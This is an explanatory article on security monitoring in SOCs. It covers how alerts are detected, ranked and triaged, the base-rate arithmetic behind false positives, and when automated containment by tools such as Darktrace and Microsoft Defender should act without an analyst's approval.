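# AI security monitoring when analysts see only the high-priority alerts

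## How the system and the analysts divide the work

Security monitoring means recording what happens on an organisation's computers and networks and searching those records for signs of attack. Even a mid-sized company can produce millions of records a day, so software does nearly all of the searching. It blocks some suspicious activity automatically and ranks the rest by importance. A small team of analysts works down the list from the top until they run out of time, and nobody reads the alerts below that point. This is a form of supervision by exception, in which people review only the cases the software has singled out.

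The analysts work in a security operations centre (SOC), which an organisation either staffs itself or hires from a provider. A raw record, such as that of a suspicious login, can go through several stages before an analyst makes a decision about it.

### From a login record to a response

Suppose someone signs in to a payroll clerk's account at 03:12 with the correct password, from a country where the clerk has never worked. The login server logs the account name, time, network address and result as an event, meaning one recorded action on a network or device. The event alone isn't alarming, because staff go on holiday and check their mail at odd hours.

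A copy of the line goes to the SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs and alerts from many sources and lets analysts search them together. Another important source is endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on computers and servers, records activity such as program starts, raises alerts and can isolate a machine from the network. The EDR software on the clerk's laptop has no record of the intrusion because the intruder is using a different computer, so the only trace so far comes from the login server.

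Next a detector checks the event. A detector is a rule or statistical model, either inside the SIEM or in a separate product, that raises an alert when one or more events look suspicious. A few rules can produce many alerts. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) collected a week of alerts from one detection product in a real company network, with a simulated attack mixed in. Six rules produced all 15,060 alerts, and the company also ran other detection products.

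Some alerts trigger autonomous blocking, in which the system takes a containment action, such as locking a clerk's account, without asking a person first. The other alerts join a queue. Each has a severity, which the author of the detection rule assigns to indicate its importance, and often a risk score, which software computes from the alert and its context. An alert about an account that can change employees' bank details might score higher than one about a trainee's account. Analysts don't open alerts below a certain rank or score, called the cut-off.

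If the clerk's alert lands above the cutoff, an analyst opens it and does triage, deciding whether to close it or investigate further. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which Tier 1 analysts do this triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate the alerts that Tier 1 doesn't close, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and look for threats on their own initiative.

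Triage mostly means answering questions that the alert leaves open, such as whether the activity is still going on, whether the clerk has ever signed in from there before, and what the account did next. The SIEM can answer some of these. The rest require knowledge of the organisation, which in the clerk's case might take only a phone call to get. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed SOC staff for *99% False Positives* and found that this kind of knowledge often settled the matter. One team spent time on heavy outgoing traffic from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had just bought that company. Another team investigated a flood of unfamiliar network traffic that came from a new security tool. Nobody had told the analysts about the tool, and the networking team sitting next to them didn't know about it either.

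If the clerk is at home asleep, someone has to reset the password, end the open sessions and isolate any machine the intruder reached from the account. The analyst may not be the person who does this. Staff at a hired SOC told Alahmadi and colleagues that they monitor and notify customers but have no authority to shut down a customer's communications, so the customer has to act on the notification.

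The analyst's verdict should then be used to refine the detection rules, so that a rule that keeps firing on people on holiday is narrowed. SOCs do review their rules this way, by hand. Ndichu and colleagues found that research has only partly systematized the practice. In their view, there is still no auditable way to feed verdicts back into the detectors without gradually suppressing too much or letting an attacker deliberately create a blind spot.

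How fast this process runs depends a good deal on whether anyone is at a desk. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reconstructs a break-in of November 2021 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility at the University of Illinois. At 03:42 the attacker got into a database server through a username that had no password. The network monitor raised no alert until 03:44, when the captured server began scanning outside machines. By the time an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off, at 07:11, the monitor had raised 1,101 alerts. That SOC operates around the clock. Even so, in the two decades of incident reports that Yang and colleagues read, attacks tended to begin outside working hours, while their discovery peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning.

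### Known patterns and learned habits

Detectors work in two basic ways, signature detection and anomaly detection, and the clerk's login could set off either kind of detector. Axelsson uses these terms in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which still shapes much of the work on the subject.

In signature detection, someone decides in advance what bad behaviour looks like and writes a pattern for it. For example, a login might match if its network address is on a list of addresses that attackers have used, or if two hundred wrong passwords came just before the right one. The method is quick and reasonably transparent, but it has difficulty detecting attacks that nobody has described yet. The research laboratory Lincoln Labs tested several signature detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency, and found that detection rates fell sharply on attacks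 that were new to the detectors. Widening a pattern can catch more variants of an attack, but it also produces more false alarms.

Anomaly detection software builds a record of what is normal for a user or machine and flags departures from it. It can therefore flag a login at an unusual hour from an unfamiliar country even if the intruder's methods are entirely new, which makes it well suited to catching the use of stolen passwords. But it also flags harmless changes, such as a clerk logging in from abroad on a honeymoon. And because the software learns from what it observes, a patient intruder can gradually get it to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

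Researchers were already proposing in 1988 to combine the two, and a SOC today typically receives alerts of both kinds in the same queue.

### Three ways to miss a threat

A missed threat is attack activity that nobody stops. It is undetected if no detector raises an alert, for example because an intruder using a clerk's account signs in from the clerk's own city at ten in the morning. It is unopened if there is an alert but it falls below the priority cut-off. It is dismissed if an analyst opens the alert and wrongly closes it, perhaps assuming that the clerk is travelling.

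Leaving aside whatever the system blocks by itself, the share of attack activity that analysts stop is a product of three shares:

share stopped = (share that raises an alert) × (share of those alerts that someone opens) × (share of opened alerts that the analyst judges correctly)

Supervision by exception depends on the product of all three factors, so a SOC that manages 90% on each stops about 73% of attacks. The product can never exceed its smallest factor. Excellent analysts cannot make up for a cut-off that hides half of the real alerts, and a good detector doesn't help if the team closes every alert by reflex. A vendor's detection rate measures only the first factor, and an audit of closed tickets measures only the third.

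Improving one factor can also worsen the others, so a SOC that detects more attacks may stop fewer. For example, the SOC might add a broad new rule so that fewer attacks go undetected. The rule produces additional alerts, most of them false. The analysts have no more hours than before, so more alerts fall below the cut-off, including some real ones. More of the alerts they do open are false, which makes them more likely to dismiss an alert hastily.

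Unopened alerts are easier to count than the threats among them, and the two counts can differ widely. Ndichu and colleagues define an uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which no analyst makes a decision, and surveys of SOCs often ask about something similar. With a perfect ranking, a team could leave 95% of its alerts unopened and miss no threats, but a poor ranking could place the one serious threat in the 5% that a team leaves unopened.

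It also matters whether one counts events or whole attacks. An attack case is one whole attack. It may produce many events and alerts, so the SOC has more than one chance to detect it. In the database break-in, the entry went undetected, but the scanning that followed revealed the attacker. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker who had stayed quiet after getting in could have been difficult to detect.

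Eleven successful attacks took place at the same centre in the years for which Yang and colleagues had network alerts. Four of them raised no relevant alert, and all four came in through compromised user accounts. Legitimate researchers sign in to that network from all over the world, so a stolen password used from abroad does not stand out. Account owners noticed two of the four attacks, and other people or tools found the other two.

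Four in eleven is a rough figure. The alerts came only from network monitoring, and endpoint software might have caught some of the attacks that the network monitor missed. But the eleven exclude any attacks that nobody ever discovered, and nearly all of those would count as undetected.

### Why most alerts are false

Most alerts are false even when the detector is very good, because the events it looks for are rare. Axelsson illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among 10,000 people, the test will most likely find the one who is sick, but it will also flag about 100 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

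In security monitoring the base rate is the share of events, or of alerts, that really belong to attacks. Write b for the base rate among events, d for the detection rate (the share of attack events that the detector flags) and f for the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless events that it flags). Bayes' rule then gives the precision, the share of alerts that are real:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

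Since b is tiny, 1 − b is almost 1, and the second term in the denominator is almost equal to f. For precision to be reasonably high, the false-alarm rate f must be about as small as b × d, which means it must be of the same order as the rate of attacks.

Axelsson works this out for a hypothetical site with a few dozen workstations. The site generates 1,000,000 log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each appearing in ten records, so b is 0.00002. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, precision is 66%. With a more believable detection rate of 70%, it is still 58%. But at one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, precision falls to about 2%, even if the detector catches every intrusion. At that rate, when Axelsson groups the records in tens, there are 100 false alarms a day and two real ones.

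As a larger example, suppose the clerk's employer records 10 million events a day and 100 of them come from attacks, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. (This volume is still modest. Ndichu and colleagues cite practitioner reports of large enterprises with tens to hundreds of billions of events a day.) The detector flags 80% of the attack events and 0.04% of the harmless ones, and for simplicity each flagged event produces one alert. It raises 80 true alerts and about 4,000 false ones from the 9,999,900 harmless events. Precision is 80 out of 4,080, or about 2%. The detector misses the other 20 attack events, so they never enter the queue.

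What would it take to do better? The table varies one thing at a time.

| Attack events flagged | Harmless events flagged | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04% | 80 | 4,000 | 2.0% |
| 100% | 0.04% | 100 | 4,000 | 2.4% |
| 80% | 0.004% | 80 | 400 | 16.7% |
| 80% | 0.0008% | 80 | 80 | 50% |

Detecting every attack would barely raise the precision. To reach 50%, the false-alarm rate has to fall by a factor of 50, from 0.04% to 0.0008%, so that the detector flags only 8 in every million harmless events. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the detector still finds the same 80 attacks. In practice, tightening a threshold to cut false alarms also loses some of the attacks. A company that insisted on a queue with few false alarms would probably miss more threats, so there is a real case for keeping the threshold loose and sorting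 the alerts afterwards.

The same arithmetic makes a quiet detector look better than it is. On the employer's figures, an event that raises no alert has a 99.9998% probability of being harmless, but with the detector switched off the probability would still be 99.999%. Accuracy over all events is a misleading way to judge a monitoring system because it reflects how rare attacks are. The working detector gets 4,020 events wrong each day, while a disconnected one would get only 100 wrong.

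Axelsson's target of one false alarm in 100,000 rests partly on his judgement that operators lose faith in a device once half of its alarms are false. He took this from studies of power stations, mills and ships, and he says that no experiments on intrusion detection existed. His comparison with real detectors is also dated. From a handful of published tests, he found the anomaly detectors at least ten times too noisy and some signature detectors close to the target. His formula, however, doesn't depend on that judgement or those tests. Ndichu and colleagues still name the base rate as a primary driver of alert fatigue, the loss of attention and accuracy in people who handle many alerts that are mostly false. At the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues could tie only 1,114 of 14.4 million alerts to successful attacks, about 0.01%.

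### Correct alerts on legitimate activity

The formula counts a false alarm as a mistake by the detector, but analysts do not always see it that way. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21, from seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and only two disagreed. Yet they split almost evenly on whether current intrusion detection systems were inadequate at detecting attacks. Six agreed, seven disagreed and seven were neutral, which would be odd if the tools were simply bad.

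The study's title comes from a lead analyst who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that the team still had to look at them. The interviews suggest that such figures include accurate alerts about legitimate activity. An incident responder at another SOC distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security happened, from what he called benign triggers, where a rule fired as intended but the activity turned out to be legitimate. For example, one rule flags outdated and vulnerable versions of Java. Many companies knowingly run outdated Java because an old system needs it, so the rule produces a large number of accurate alerts.

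One customer, a furniture seller, set off a database attack alarm each time it sold a drop table, apparently a kind of folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers try to insert through web forms, so a rule raises an alarm when those words appear. The analyst thought the rule was poor but could not switch it off, because it might one day catch a real attack.

In "99% False Positives", Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consists mostly of benign triggers. This is plausible, but the evidence is thinner than the title implies. The figure was one person's estimate, and the explanation came chiefly from someone at a different organisation, so the study does not establish the proportion at any organisation. Most of the SOCs were British, and several belonged to the security industry. The study also reflects its period, since only two of the 20 people surveyed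 used tools based on machine learning.

Yang and colleagues later worked with two analysts at one SOC to sort its 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause. At least 49% were benign triggers. Another 27% came from failed attack attempts, mostly scans, and the researchers could not explain the remaining 24% even after considerable manual work. The benign triggers included 2.7 million alerts caused by outside firms the centre had hired to test its defences, and about 2.6 million that only reported logging failures. Benign triggers were the largest group, as the interviews would suggest, but their share was far below 99%.

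Precision at the centre depends on how the failed attempts are counted. It was about 27% if an alert on a real but unsuccessful attack counts as true, and 0.01% if only successful attacks count. Both figures describe the same alerts, so a precision figure is of little use to readers unless the SOC also gives its definition.

Benign triggers and plain false alarms are both false positives, because both are alerts on harmless activity, but they need different remedies. Rewriting the rule can fix a false alarm. Recognising a benign trigger takes facts that the organisation has to supply, such as that a server with a weak encryption key is about to be retired, or that this week's scan comes from a contractor. Often nobody has written these facts down. At the supercomputing centre, the most persistent "attacker" address, active on 573 days, belonged to a scanner that a SOC member had set up to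 test the blocking system and never documented. Exempting known addresses from a rule helps, but the rule will then miss an intruder who gains control of an exempt machine.

This dependence on local knowledge is a large part of why people are still in the loop. In the 2022 survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 18 of 20 practitioners said that automated systems alone cannot detect possible attacks and do the first analysis of them, though practitioners have an interest in that answer. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies published before and since. They find that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work, and they include analysts' contextual judgement among the things that software does not replace. The evidence is limited partly because only a small subset of the 87 studies tested a system in a working SOC. The rest relied on public benchmarks,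 simulations or small synthetic datasets, most of which contain neither the organisation's context nor a record of its analysts' decisions.

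## Deciding what the system may block on its own

An organisation can let the software act first against attacks that would do their damage before an analyst could plausibly respond. If the software locks the payroll clerk's account at 03:13, a minute after the sign-in, an intruder has only that minute to use it. But if the person signing in was the clerk, in a hotel abroad, the clerk can't work until someone at the help desk is available to unlock the account. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on the action, the machine and how soon a person would otherwise have looked.

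### Actions and permissions

Containment actions range from ones that hardly anyone notices to ones that stop a business.

| Action | Effect on an intruder | Effect if the alert is false | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a connection | Loses one channel, such as a download | One transfer or web page fails | Lift the block |
| Quarantine a file | Can't run the file | A program or document disappears | Restore the file |
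| Hold a device to its usual behaviour | Can't do anything new from the device | Routine work continues, new tasks fail | Lift the restriction |
| Disable an account | Loses the stolen identity | One person can't work | Enable the account again |
| Isolate a server | Loses the machine and the route through it | Everyone who uses the service loses it | Reconnect, then repair interrupted work |

The order is rough. Isolating a trainee's laptop is milder than disabling the account under which the payroll program runs every night.

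The organisation also decides how much approval each action needs. In the most permissive mode, the software acts and records what it did. Under "act, then ask", it imposes the block at once, usually for a limited time, and asks an analyst to confirm or lift it. If nobody answers, the block stays in place until it expires. Under "ask first", it proposes the block and waits for approval, so the attack continues if nobody answers. In a rehearsal setting, which the security company Darktrace calls Passive Mode, the software blocks nothing and only reports what it would have done.

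One organisation can use all of these at once. It might let the software drop connections without approval, isolate laptops and seek approval afterwards, and get approval before doing anything to the payment server.

### How Darktrace picks an action

Darktrace's software relies on anomaly detection, but it does not block every departure from a device's normal behaviour. In a patent application for the company, Humphrey and Bazalgette describe software that links small abnormalities into a chain and evaluates the chain as a whole. The software may notify a person about the chain or, if it classifies the chain as an actual threat, the response module acts.

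In its automatic setting, according to Darktrace, the software then picks an action based on the details of the alert. If a device behaves suspiciously towards a shared folder on port 445, which Windows uses for file sharing, the software may block only connections to that port. It can also block every future connection of the same type, limit the device to activity that is normal for it or for similar devices, stop all its incoming or outgoing traffic, or quarantine it. If the customer has connected a firewall or another company's endpoint software, the software can have that product do the blocking.

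If the suspicious activity continues, the response gets harsher. *Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (Heinemeyer, 2019) describes a ransomware attack on a customer using Darktrace's Human Confirmation mode, in which the software asks before acting. One computer downloaded a program from a server that no other device on the network had ever contacted, and the software proposed blocking that server's address and port. When the computer contacted the server again, the software proposed blocking all the computer's outgoing traffic. The computer then made more than 160,000 failed connections inside the network, a sign of scanning, and went quiet for four days.

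When the computer became active again, it contacted 38 other devices and infected 28 of them. At 08:03 the software proposed restricting the computer to its usual behaviour, and at 08:43 it proposed blocking all the computer's outgoing connections. No one approved either proposal, and at least 40 devices eventually encrypted files.

Heinemeyer, who works for Darktrace, argues that the first block would have ended the attack. That is plausible but untestable. The case is also weaker evidence of the need for machine speed than it looks, because the team had about five days to press a button and failed to do so for lack of attention.

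### How Microsoft decides to disrupt an attack

Microsoft describes three stages in automatic attack disruption, a feature of its Defender security suite. Defender first links signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident. It then identifies the devices and accounts the attacker controls, and finally it contains them.

The payroll clerk's login suggests why the linking matters. A sign-in at 03:12 from a new country is ambiguous on its own. But if the clerk was also emailed a link to a fake login page the day before, and a mail rule just created on the account hides replies from the bank, few innocent explanations fit all three events.

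Defender can disable the account. It can also "contain" the user, which leaves the account active in the company's directory but makes protected computers reject it. For devices, containment blocks communication with the suspect machine, while isolation temporarily cuts off all the machine's own traffic except its link to the security services.

Microsoft claims at least 99% confidence for these containment actions, based on production data. By confidence it means precision, so at most one block in a hundred should affect harmless activity. Microsoft tests new detectors in audit mode before releasing them in stages. The 99% is Microsoft's own figure, and precision could well be lower for a customer with unusual working habits.

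### Playbooks that people approve in advance

A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform carries out playbooks, which are response plans that staff wrote beforehand. A playbook for the clerk's login might go like this:

1. Check whether the network address is on a list of known attackers' addresses.
2. Check the travel calendar for the clerk.
3. If the clerk has no trip booked and the account can change bank details, end all its sessions and lock it for two hours.
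4. Otherwise, send the clerk a question by phone.
5. In either case, open a ticket with the results.

People decided in advance what a simple playbook like this does with every alert that meets its conditions, and it doesn't estimate a probability when it runs. It is therefore about as precise as the detection rule and the playbook's own checks. If nobody keeps the travel calendar up to date, step 3 will lock out many users who are on holiday.

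*Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre released in May 2025 with the US agencies CISA and NSA and other partners, is cautious about this kind of automation. A badly configured platform may mistake normal behaviour for an incident, isolate it and disrupt services. To avoid that, the agencies want security staff to choose which steps to automate, engineers to build them, developers to check the effect on in-house software, and lawyers or compliance staff to review the legal risks. They consider SOAR usually unsuitable for an organisation that has no SIEM, has only just set one up, or lacks an experienced security team, and say such an organisation should get its log analysis working first.

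Conversely, they warn that staff who distrust the automation may leave an expensive platform unused, much as the US retailer Target had switched off automatic malware removal before its 2013 breach.

The agencies also warn that if an intruder is already inside during the first weeks, while the security team establishes a baseline of normal behaviour, the baseline may include the intruder's activity. A block that holds a device to its usual behaviour, as Darktrace's can, would then allow that activity.

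### The probability at which a block pays

Let p be the probability that an alert belongs to an attack. How high p should be before the system blocks depends on D, the loss from a wrong block, and L, the loss that the organisation averts by blocking now instead of waiting for an analyst.

A block does needless damage only if the alert is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × D. Waiting does damage only if the alert is real, so its expected cost is p × L. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

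(1 − p) × D < p × L

and therefore when

p > D / (D + L)

Suppose that isolating an employee's laptop by mistake costs $200 in lost work and help-desk time, and that an intruder left on it until an analyst arrives does $20,000 of additional damage. The threshold for blocking is 200 / 20,200, or about 1%. For a payment server, suppose a wrong block costs $100,000 in lost sales and waiting costs $200,000. The threshold is then 100,000 / 300,000, or about 33%. The software needs much stronger evidence to block the server, even though the server is the more valuable target, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a wrong block to the cost of waiting, which is 1 to 100 for the laptop and 1 to 2 for the server.

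L is easy to overstate because it covers only the damage that an early block prevents, not the whole cost of the attack. If an analyst is on shift at noon and answers within five minutes, waiting might cost only $10,000, and the server's threshold rises to 91%. At night, when nobody is on shift, it returns to 33%. That is a good reason to let the software block more on its own outside working hours, and Darktrace lets its customers restrict autonomous action to certain times, devices or events. No analyst ever reviews an alert that falls below the cut-off, so L for that alert is close to the full cost of the attack.

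The formula behind the 1% threshold works for one more block on top of a manageable number, with L counted once per attack. At the employer, 2% of all alerts are real, so if every alert concerned a laptop, the threshold would seem to justify isolating a laptop 4,080 times a day. But an attack only needs stopping once, however many alerts it raises. If the 80 true alerts came from eight attacks, blocking on every alert would avert 8 × $20,000, or $160,000, in losses, while the 4,000 wrong blocks would cost $800,000. D would also rise above $200, because a help desk that can free ten laptops in a day cannot free thousands.

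The other difficulty is estimating p. A risk score of 90 out of 100 can't be read as a 90% probability unless someone has checked it against outcomes. The natural way to check is the rehearsal setting, in which the detector runs without blocking, analysts judge each block it would have made, and someone counts how many were correct.

It takes many cases to show that a system meets a high precision standard. After n correct blocks and no wrong ones, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of 99% precision therefore takes about 300 correct blocks in a row, while three in a row are fair evidence that precision is above 33%. The count has to start again when the detector changes.

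Microsoft's 99% is a very demanding standard. As a threshold, it would suit an action for which a wrong block does 99 times as much harm as waiting. A vendor has reason to be strict, because one bad detector could disrupt many customers, who might then switch the feature off. But an organisation that relies only on blocks that meet this standard will probably miss many worthwhile ones, especially on laptops.

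### How much time attackers leave

The faster an attacker moves, the more damage they can do while the system waits for a person to act. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells endpoint software, measures breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. In 2025 the average for criminal intrusions was 29 minutes, and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes that average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In the 2021 break-in at the supercomputing centre, almost three and a half hours passed between the first alert and an analyst cutting off the server, about seven times the 2025 average breakout time.

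Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to another group, which may deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that the median time to that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that this handoff pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. The second group isn't necessarily at a keyboard 22 seconds later. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so there is no sale to wait for. The faster handoff still matters for ranking alerts. Mandiant warns that minor alerts can become major compromises very quickly, and a busy team is least likely to open those alerts.

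Some attackers work slowly. The median time intruders spent on a network before being discovered rose from 11 to 14 days in Mandiant's latest figures, mainly because of long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers who get themselves hired. Blocking these intruders within seconds gains little, and detecting them at all is the harder problem. Both companies draw on their own cases and sell help with fast attacks, so their numbers cover only the attacks that come to them. The numbers are still good enough to rule out asking before blocking a quick intrusion at night, unless someone is awake to answer.

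Darktrace (2022) describes such a night at a customer in the Asia-Pacific region. Shortly after midnight on 15 August, someone got into an internet-facing device, probably by guessing its password. At 06:07 the device downloaded an archive from an unfamiliar server, and at 06:36 Darktrace's software proposed blocking all its outgoing connections for an hour. The customer used Human Confirmation mode, and nobody confirmed the block. At 06:59 the device downloaded what was probably XorDDoS, malware that uses infected machines to flood others with traffic. The customer quarantined the device at 08:54, more than two hours after the proposal. Unlike in the ransomware case of 2019, the useful time to act was the 23 minutes between the proposal and the second download, early in the morning, and "act, then ask" would have started the block in that time.

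### When the software blocks the wrong thing

On 13 January 2023, Microsoft Defender started deleting shortcuts to ordinary programs from Windows computers. *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) traces the deletions to false positives from one rule, meant to stop Office macros from calling certain Windows functions. An update had changed what the rule matched. The deletions affected only customers who had installed the update and set the rule to block.

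Shortcuts to Chrome, Firefox, Slack and many other programs disappeared, along with some program files. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender update kills Start Menu shortcuts and program files on Windows*, Microsoft told administrators they could temporarily put the rule into audit mode, and released a corrected rule a day later. The corrected rule did not restore anything, so customers had to recreate the shortcuts and reinstall the programs. Microsoft supplied a recovery script to help.

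A missing shortcut is about the least harm a wrong block can do, so the formula would have allowed this action on weak evidence. The episode was harmful because the same mistake occurred on many machines at once, and the formula assesses each block separately. Limiting how often a single rule may act in an hour, and requiring human approval beyond that limit, would guard against this. Moving the files to quarantine instead of deleting them would have made recovery far easier.

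The much larger outage of July 2024 had a different cause. A faulty update to CrowdStrike's endpoint software crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. The software had not mistaken harmless activity for an attack or taken any action to contain one, so setting every action to "ask first" would not have helped. Releasing updates to a few machines at a time limits both kinds of accident.

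Neither event is much evidence of how often systems block wrongly on an ordinary day. The deletions of 2023 became public because they hit many organisations on one morning. A single locked-out clerk doesn't make the news, and vendors like to write about the attacks their products stopped or would have stopped. An organisation therefore has to count its own wrong blocks to know how often they happen.

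### Exemptions, expiry, rollback and review

The simplest way to protect a critical machine from automated blocking is to exempt it. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how to exempt user accounts, groups of devices and network addresses, but advises against it because attackers can use an exempt machine. An organization that exempts a payment server needs someone on call who is authorized to isolate it.

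Microsoft offers several levels of automation for a group of devices, from full automation to none. It states separately that attack disruption acts without approval even at the levels in between. An administrator could reasonably expect otherwise, because one of those levels requires approval for all remediation actions. Only "no automated response" exempts the group from attack disruption, and that setting also turns off automated investigation for the group. To opt out of attack disruption entirely, a customer has to open a support case.

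An expiry time limits the damage from a wrong block that nobody notices, but the block has to last until a person can review it. In the XorDDoS case, the one-hour block proposed at 06:36 would have ended 78 minutes before the customer acted at 08:54, unless the software had blocked the device again, although Darktrace says the hour would have given staff enough time to get back online. At night, a sensible block lasts until the next shift has had time to review it.

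Rollback means that someone can reverse the action quickly. Microsoft lets analysts re-enable an account or release a device from the same screen that lists the automatic actions. Rollback is worth practising, and it's worth checking who or what else can lift a block. Microsoft warns that a company may have a script that regularly makes sure every current employee's account is enabled. Such a script would re-enable the clerk's account, and the intruder could use it again. Help desk staff could also let an intruder back in. Help Net Security reports that one criminal group keeps phoning help desks, posing as employees who need a password reset, so the help desk should verify the caller before it unlocks anything.

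An analyst should also review every block, even those that look obviously right, to restore access for people the software locked out by mistake, provide the counts the organisation uses to estimate p, and check whether the attack is over. After the customer in the XorDDoS case quarantined its device, the malware on it kept trying to connect to its controllers, and the device stayed on the network until 7 September, more than three weeks later. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners add regular exercises with simulated attacks to confirm that the platform responds as intended.

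### The employer's 30 blocks

In the running example, the employer's system blocks on 30 of the day's 4,080 alerts. It is right in 27 cases and wrong in three, a precision of 90%. If all three mistakes affect laptops, they cost $600.

The average precision is well above both thresholds, but an individual rule could be much less precise. Suppose one rule made five of the blocks and all three of the mistakes. Its precision would be 40%, which is more than enough for laptops but barely enough for the payment server. The employer should calculate each rule's precision over more than one day before deciding what that rule may isolate.

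The remaining 4,050 alerts go to the queue, and 53 of them are true. Blocking has barely shortened the queue but has removed a third of the true alerts from it, so precision drops from 2.0% to 1.3%. Because blocking removed the software's highest-confidence alerts, analysts are left with the less obvious attacks, among almost as many false alerts as before.

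## Ranking the alerts that remain

After the automatic blocks, the employer's queue holds 4,050 alerts a day, and 53 of them are true. The analysts have time to open 280. If they picked alerts at random, they would find about four true ones, so how many they find depends heavily on how the software ranks the alerts.

### Sorting by severity

The simplest way to rank alerts is by severity, a label that each detection rule's author chooses in advance. Sigma, a common open format for these rules, has five severity levels, from informational to critical.

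When severity is set per rule, every alert from a rule carries the same label. A sign-in from a new country might be "medium" whether the account belongs to a trainee or the payroll clerk, and whether it was then idle or used to download every payslip in the company. The label describes the behaviour the rule looks for but leaves out the circumstances, which are mostly what distinguish an attack from an employee signing in on holiday.

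Five levels are also too few. If the 4,050 alerts were spread evenly across them, each level would hold 810, and the analysts would run out of time a third of the way through "critical". And the labels come from many authors who judge severity differently, so "high" in one product may mean about the same as "medium" in another.

Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026) measured how much severity misleads analysts in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*. They work at Microsoft and built the ranking that its Defender suite now uses for incidents, which are groups of related alerts. For each of 1,000 customer organisations, security researchers read the whole queue and, without seeing any software's ranking, ranked the 20 incidents that analysts should look at first. The table shows the share of the security researchers' top ten incidents that also appeared in the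 top ten of each automatic ranking.

| Order of the queue | Share of the experts' top ten |
|---|---|
| Random | 9.5% |
| By time | 13.7% |
| By number of alerts in the incident | 46.7% |
| By highest severity | 52.1% |
| Microsoft's ranking | 92.8% |

So severity is far better than nothing, but it leaves out nearly half of what experts would open first.

Microsoft's formula scores an incident by adding up the contributions of its components, such as the detector that fired, the attack technique, and whether a critical machine is involved. Each component gets a weight of log((N + 1) / (n + 1)), where N is the number of past incidents and n is the number that contained the component. A component found in one incident in 1,000 weighs about ten times as much as one found in half of them. Each time a component is repeated within an incident, it adds less to the score. In an incident of average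 length, a component that appears f times counts 3f / (f + 2) times, so ten appearances count two and a half times as much as one, and more appearances can never count more than three times as much.

Rarity alone can be misleading, because a customer's own rule may attach unusual labels to trivial events. Microsoft's researchers therefore correct the weights by hand, multiplying them by factors from 0.1 to 2, mostly to reduce the influence of signals they know are worthless. Without those corrections, agreement with the experts falls from 92.8% to 79.3%.

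The 92.8% result is somewhat less impressive than it looks because security researchers supplied both the corrections and the reference rankings, so some of the agreement may come from shared opinions. The study also measured agreement with experts rather than attacks caught, and a real incident can rank low because it is unimportant.

### Risk-based alerting

Many security teams already use another method, risk-based alerting, which scores an alert partly by the other alerts around it. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic are each unremarkable, but all three on one computer within a day suggest that malware has got in and is sending data out. This method needs neither expert corrections nor past verdicts.

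The method dates from 2018 and spread mainly among customers of Splunk, which sells a SIEM. Usually, the software adds up risk points for each user or machine and notifies an analyst when the total passes a threshold. At Splunk's conferences, companies have reported large gains, and one said it had cut its alerts by 80%, but Uetz and colleagues were the first to test the method systematically. They dropped the threshold and gave every alert a score, so analysts can work down the list for as long as they have time.

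They also searched Splunk's guides and conference talks for the assumptions behind the rules in use. Three assumptions covered ten of the twelve rules they found, and they added two of their own.

| Hypothesis | What raises an alert's score | Best time window |
|---|---|---|
| Rule level | A higher severity label | None |
| Accumulation | More alerts from the same machine or address | One minute |
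| Variety | More different rules firing on the same machine or address | One hour |
| Rarity | Fewer alerts of the same type | One day |
| Aperiodicity | Alerts of that type arriving at irregular times | One day |

Accumulation should catch bursts, such as a scan that sets off hundreds of alerts in a minute. Variety helps distinguish an intruder from a misconfigured program, which can also produce hundreds of alerts, but usually from one rule, while an intruder who takes several steps tends to set off several. Aperiodicity lowers the score of false alerts that recur on a schedule, such as one that a backup job raises every night at two.

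Each hypothesis yields a score between 0 and 1, and the overall score is a weighted average of the five.

### Seven alerts scored by hand

A simplified version with three of the hypotheses shows how the scores work. Suppose the system did not block the 03:12 sign-in to the payroll clerk's account. The intruder hid the bank's replies with a mail rule at 03:20 and downloaded the payslips at 03:31. Four false alerts also arrived that night.

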